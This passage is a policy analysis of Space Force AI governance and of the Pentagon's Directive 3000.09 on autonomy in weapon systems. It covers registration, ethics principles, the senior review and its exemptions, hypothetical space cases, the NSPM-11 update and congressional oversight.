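In a hypothetical case, a squadron that flies communications satellites wants a language-model assistant. The assistant reads manuals and incoming telemetry, explains alarms and suggests what to do, and a human operator sends every command. In trials it handles common alarms well, but for one rare battery fault it confidently recommends a procedure for a different type of satellite.

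Under the 2025 plan, the squadron would register the assistant in CLARA by the end of September, and its field command might discuss the entry at a quarterly governance meeting. To test the assistant, the squadron could use the benchmark from Space Systems Command, if that command had found one in time. It could also use standards for bringing models into the service's test and training environment, which S6 and Space Training and Readiness Command were due to deliver by the same date (task 1.2.5). The battery error would show up only if the benchmark included rare alarms.

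The plan doesn't assign anyone to decide whether the error is serious enough to keep the assistant out of the control room. The squadron's commander would probably decide, perhaps with advice from the field command's data and AI officer. A disagreement between them could go to the service-wide data and AI board, but the plan has no procedure for sending it there.

Under the 2026 strategy, registration would presumably continue, since the department wants to see all AI development across its organisations. The squadron's leaders would probably count as "mission owners", the strategy's term for those who bring AI into their own area of work and whose primary responsibility is to deliver capability quickly. The testers would gather enough evidence for a quick decision, which might sensibly be to field the assistant for common alarms, block it from answering questions about batteries, and keep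 testing it in use. That could well be safer than leaving tired operators to search the manuals by hand for another year.

Suppose, though, that the testers want two more months to study rare faults before anyone uses the assistant. The squadron could report the delay to the Center for Excellence as friction. If the matter was not settled there, it could go to the department's board and then to the Barrier Removal Board, which could waive the extra tests unless a statute required them. An operator who thought the assistant was unsafe could go to the commander or the testers, but the strategy has no similar process for escalating a request to slow down.

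### The missing ethics language

The omission of ethics may change nothing. The Ethical Principles cover the whole Defense Department and, like the law of war, stay in force whether or not the Space Force repeats them in a yearly task list. The Department of the Air Force's Chief Data and AI Office already leads responsible-AI policy for both the Air Force and the Space Force. Some of the department's guidance is also not public, including its March 2024 AI acquisitions guidebook, which covers testing and legal questions and is open only to people with an access card.

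This argument is persuasive about what the rules are, but less so about what busy staff do. The 2025 plan repeats a duty from above when the Space Force wants people to carry it out. Staff of the department's Chief Information Officer issued a policy on AI registration in November 2024, yet the plan still gave registration its own task number and due date four months later. An officer with several numbered tasks due by September will probably finish those before looking for unnumbered duties in a Pentagon memo from 2020. No public record shows a Space Force programme either skipping or completing an ethics review, so this is an inference from how the plan works.

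The Air Force offers a useful comparison. On 27 May 2026, five weeks after the department released its strategy, its main command for combat aircraft issued Air Combat Command's *Data and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance* (2026), a mandatory instruction. The instruction implements the 2026 AI Strategy, but it also sets out all five Ethical Principles, cites the Pathway and follows most of its tenets by name. It gives people specific duties:

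- The command's AI officer must make sure that projects comply with the ethical principles, and must oversee systems after they enter service.
- Commanders must set up procedures for reporting statistical bias or misuse of AI.
- Units must assess themselves every year, including for blind spots in ethical compliance.

Air Combat Command also wrote responsible AI into its requirements for new systems, the part of the Pathway that the Space Force's plan does not cover. But it adapted the principles to the new politics. The Pentagon's "equitable" principle originally aimed to minimise unintended bias. Air Combat Command's version requires guarding against "unlawful discrimination" and prioritising ideological neutrality.

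The instruction shows that a command could still assign the older ethical duties after the 2026 AI Strategy took effect, and that at least one command thought it necessary to write them down. It doesn't prove that anyone follows them. The instruction excludes the Space Force, but a Space Force field command could presumably issue its own without any change in Pentagon policy.

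## Directive 3000.09 and weapons in space

The Ethical Principles have more force over weapons than over other military AI, because senior officials must check certain weapons against them before a project can go ahead. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires this check. It binds the Space Force, although the service's own plans do not mention it. The first version dates from 2012, and the latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense. It mainly added clarifications, a flowchart and a working group to help programmes through the process.

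### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive has three main categories, which depend on who selects the target:

- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects and engages targets by itself, but its operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
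- A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

A semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack. A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank does not qualify, so a weapon sent to find and destroy any tank of that model would be autonomous.

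The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that these categories depend on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is. Even an old weapon can be autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys enemy radar transmitters.

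Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not fix a level. In a 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon. The Congressional Research Service adds that human judgment does not require manual control. People can also exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

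In June 2026 a Defense Department official said that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive's text does not support this stricter account. It does not ban autonomous weapons, and it describes how officials can approve one. It is not publicly known whether officials have approved any. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

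### What the directive covers

The directive applies throughout the Defense Department, from a weapon's design to its use in combat. It covers lethal and non-lethal force, whether kinetic, such as a missile strike, or non-kinetic, such as jamming. It has no separate rules for space, which it mentions only in a list of places where remotely operated platforms may work.

Much of what the Space Force operates falls outside Directive 3000.09, because satellites for communications, navigation and missile warning carry no weapons. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. It also does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, mines or unexploded ordnance.

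### The senior review

Every weapon the directive covers needs realistic testing and a legal review. Some autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding.

Formal development begins at Milestone B for a major programme, or after a comparable design review for a smaller one. The first three approvers are the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer. They must verify that the design leaves room for human judgment, limits the chance and consequences of failure, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intends. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from the operator.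 The programme needs a test plan, a preliminary legal review and, if the weapon contains AI, a plan for following the Ethical Principles and the Pathway.

Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, even if it is still a prototype. At this stage, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering as an approver. The approvers now need evidence instead of plans: tests under realistic conditions that include enemy countermeasures, trained operators, a completed legal review and a way to monitor the weapon in service. The programme must also have shown that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

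A weapon may have to go through both approvals again if its algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings change substantially. This could matter a great deal for AI because developers update models often, but the directive lets reviewers decide which changes count as substantial.

Four categories do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
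- operator-supervised weapons that defend installations with personnel, or platforms with people on board, against sudden attacks or attacks by large numbers of weapons at once;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed vehicles or vessels that are remotely piloted or autonomous;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel (equipment, as opposed to people).

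The two exemptions for operator-supervised weapons also apply only if the weapon attacks materiel. Exempt weapons still go through normal acquisition approval, and programmes should record why the exemption applies. If there is an urgent military need, any of the four senior reviewers can ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the review.

### Who does what

| Official or body | Main duties under the directive |
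|---|---|
| Under Secretary for Policy | Oversees the policy, receives requests for senior review, takes part in both approvals and assigns the working group's chair |
| Pentagon AI office | Monitors AI in these weapons, issues guidance on testing it and helps turn the Ethical Principles and the Pathway into testable requirements |
| Secretaries of the military departments | Develop and test weapons, arrange legal reviews, certify operators' training and submit weapons for senior review |
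| Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group | Supports the reviewers and advises programmes, including on whether a weapon needs senior review |

The Secretary of the Air Force holds these duties for the Space Force. The Pentagon AI office has a representative on the working group but no vote on approvals.

The Space Force data and AI office has no role under the directive. The "CDAO" to which the directive assigns several duties is the Pentagon AI office. The Secretary of the Air Force could presumably delegate some work under the directive to the Space Force office, and its staff could help a weapons programme document its data or prepare for testing. But if the office thought an AI-enabled weapon was unsafe, the directive would give it no formal way to stop the programme or send the matter to the reviewers.

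The directive reproduces all five Ethical Principles and requires the design, development, deployment and use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them and with the Pathway. This is much stronger than the treatment of ethics in the Space Force's plans, because the senior reviewers cannot properly approve an AI-enabled weapon without considering the principles. The directive also keeps a formal role for the principles even though the 2026 AI Strategy does not cite them.

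Exempt weapons must meet the same ethical requirement, but the three senior officials do not have to verify this. Verification depends on whether the Pentagon AI office and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering have produced good tests of the principles, and some principles are hard to test.

### Three illustrations in space

The following cases are invented, but they show how much depends on what a system does and whom it defends.

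Suppose collision-avoidance software on an unarmed satellite detects a piece of debris and fires the thrusters without waiting for an operator. The directive does not apply, however autonomous the software is, because the satellite is an unarmed platform and the software is not a weapon system. A mistake could still wreck the satellite or push it into another one, so the programme would need good engineering and testing under other rules. The Ethical Principles would also apply, but without the directive's senior review. If the Space Force used the same software to ram an enemy satellite deliberately, its own satellite would arguably become a weapon and no longer qualify for the exclusion.

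For example, software could rank possible targets for a ground-based jammer, which interferes with signals to and from enemy satellites, and an operator could then choose one. If the jammer counts as a weapon system, it would be semi-autonomous and need no senior review. It would still need testing, a legal review and controls that its operator can readily understand.

An operator who accepts every recommendation within two seconds is still formally selecting the targets. The directive requires training and a clear interface, but it sets no minimum time or effort for the decision. If the Space Force then added a mode in which the software chose a satellite and started jamming by itself, the jammer would become autonomous but could still be exempt as a non-lethal, non-kinetic weapon used against materiel. One argument for the exemption is that operators can usually end jamming by switching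 off the transmitter. But jamming the wrong satellite could cut off ambulances or ships that rely on it, and the exemption does not depend on how serious those consequences might be.

A missile interceptor system that selects and attacks incoming missiles while an operator watches, ready to stop it, is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If it protects a base with people on it from a sudden missile attack, it is exempt from senior review, even if the interceptors are elsewhere on the network. A system that protects a whole region from orbit fits the exemption for "local defense" of installations much less well, and the programme would probably need senior review.

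An interceptor that guards an uncrewed satellite is harder to classify. The exemption for remotely piloted or autonomous "vehicles and/or vessels" might cover it, but the directive does not specify whether a satellite counts as a vehicle. The programme could ask the working group. The interceptor also may not meet the definition of operator-supervised if an engagement lasts only a few seconds and the operator cannot stop it in time.

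### NSPM-11 and the missing update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which seeks to speed up the use of AI in national security and replaces an earlier presidential memorandum on the subject.

As of early December, the 2023 text is the latest public version of the directive. The department may have finished an update without releasing it, but a delay seems more likely because the department published the 2023 version.

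NSPM-11 gives only general instructions for the update. The directive must keep up with AI's capabilities, ensure "deliberate adoption" that respects the chain of command, and fit the memorandum's wider policy. Under that policy, AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to the "governable" principle. Commanders remain accountable for protecting civil liberties, and agencies must test their AI rigorously. The memorandum does not cite the Ethical Principles or the Pathway, so the Pentagon could comply and still drop the paragraphs that now tie AI-enabled weapons to both.

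The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable or block the use of an AI system that troops depend on. This goes further than the "any lawful use" clause because it covers a supplier's technical control over its product as well as the contract terms. The requirement makes the military's own off switch and testing more important.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, questioned the pace of the rewrite in a letter of 12 June. He was worried partly about military effectiveness, because an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied civilians and the host country might then restrict US bases or flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In the letter, Gallego (2026) also raised concerns about harm from targeting recommendations by AI decision-support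 systems, which the current directive covers only in part.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is another reason to update the directive. Secretary Hegseth announced the command on 30 September, with "service-like authorities" to spread drones and robots through the military. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its planners aim for initial operations by 1 October 2027. The military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies are now responsible for submitting weapons for senior review. If the new command can develop its own weapons, the directive should make clear who submits them.

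### The argument over definitions

Much AI for targeting runs in command software rather than in weapons. The Maven Smart System, which Deputy Secretary Feinberg made a formal acquisition programme in March 2026, began as software for intelligence and targeting. Such a tool can inform attacks by many weapons without clearly being part of any of them. The directive could therefore apply to a missile but not to the software used to propose its target.

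*Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon should close this gap. Bondar and Mande start from the directive's test of whether a system can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and orders strikes could meet that test even if every drone it commands is simple. They would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as any "agent" with this ability, whether it sits inside a munition or directs one from elsewhere.

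This argument is persuasive for software that gives the order to fire, because moving that decision from a missile to a server should not remove it from review. But Bondar and Mande also suggest that the directive should cover any military agent whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. That is much broader than their definition, and could include software that plans fuel deliveries for a bombing raid. Three senior officials could not usefully review every system covered.

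Just Security argues for smaller changes to the directive. Its main example is a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt for each tank as part of the original group or whether a person must select the targets again. The same problem could arise in orbit if an operator approved jamming three satellites flying together and one moved away.

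The article also calls for clearer treatment of AI agents that make and carry out multi-step plans, and of weapons that can act autonomously but that the military chooses to operate with more human control. The Altius drone, made by the defence company Anduril, is reportedly one such weapon. It can recognise and track targets by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack.

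The two proposals are closer than their titles suggest, since both would have the Pentagon deal with software beyond the individual weapon. The smaller change would probably be enough for the clearest cases. The existing definition of autonomy already works for software that selects and attacks targets. The Pentagon needs to settle when command software counts as part of a "weapon system", because the directive excludes everything else. For the jammer's recommendation software, the answer would determine whether its developers have to meet the directive's testing and ethical requirements. Counting the software as part of a weapon system would not by itself require senior review, because a person still chooses the target.

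### Congress and the power to waive the review

Congress has set three reporting requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. Each year through 2029, the Secretary must report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A fiscal 2026 law added a requirement to give notice of any waiver issued under the directive. These requirements help Congress find out what the Pentagon has done, but they do not make weapons or waivers subject to congressional approval or guarantee that the public will see the reports.

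As worded, the 2026 AI Strategy would let the Barrier Removal Board waive the directive's senior review, including the check against the Ethical Principles, because the directive is not a statute. There is no public sign that the board has done so.

Under the directive, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering can request a waiver for urgent military need, but the Deputy Secretary decides whether to grant it. The board, which the same Under Secretary is responsible for setting up, could grant waivers without an urgent military need. Pentagon lawyers might also argue that the board's waivers rest on Hegseth's memo and are not issued "under" the directive, so the Pentagon need not notify Congress. That reading would defeat the apparent purpose of the notice law, and the possibility that lawyers could adopt it is a good reason to close the gap.

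The law of war and the President's instructions in NSPM-11 on testing and control would still apply after a waiver. But NSPM-11 does not require three senior officials to approve each weapon, so that review could still be waived.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a defence bill the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would put the existing review into law. The bill would also require ways for operators to supervise and stop a weapon, records of how it selected its targets, and central collection of data on failures and near misses. It would rely heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose proposed budget the department had cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version would instead require the Pentagon to update its policy and give it more discretion over the content. Only the Senate version would clearly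 put the review beyond the board's power.
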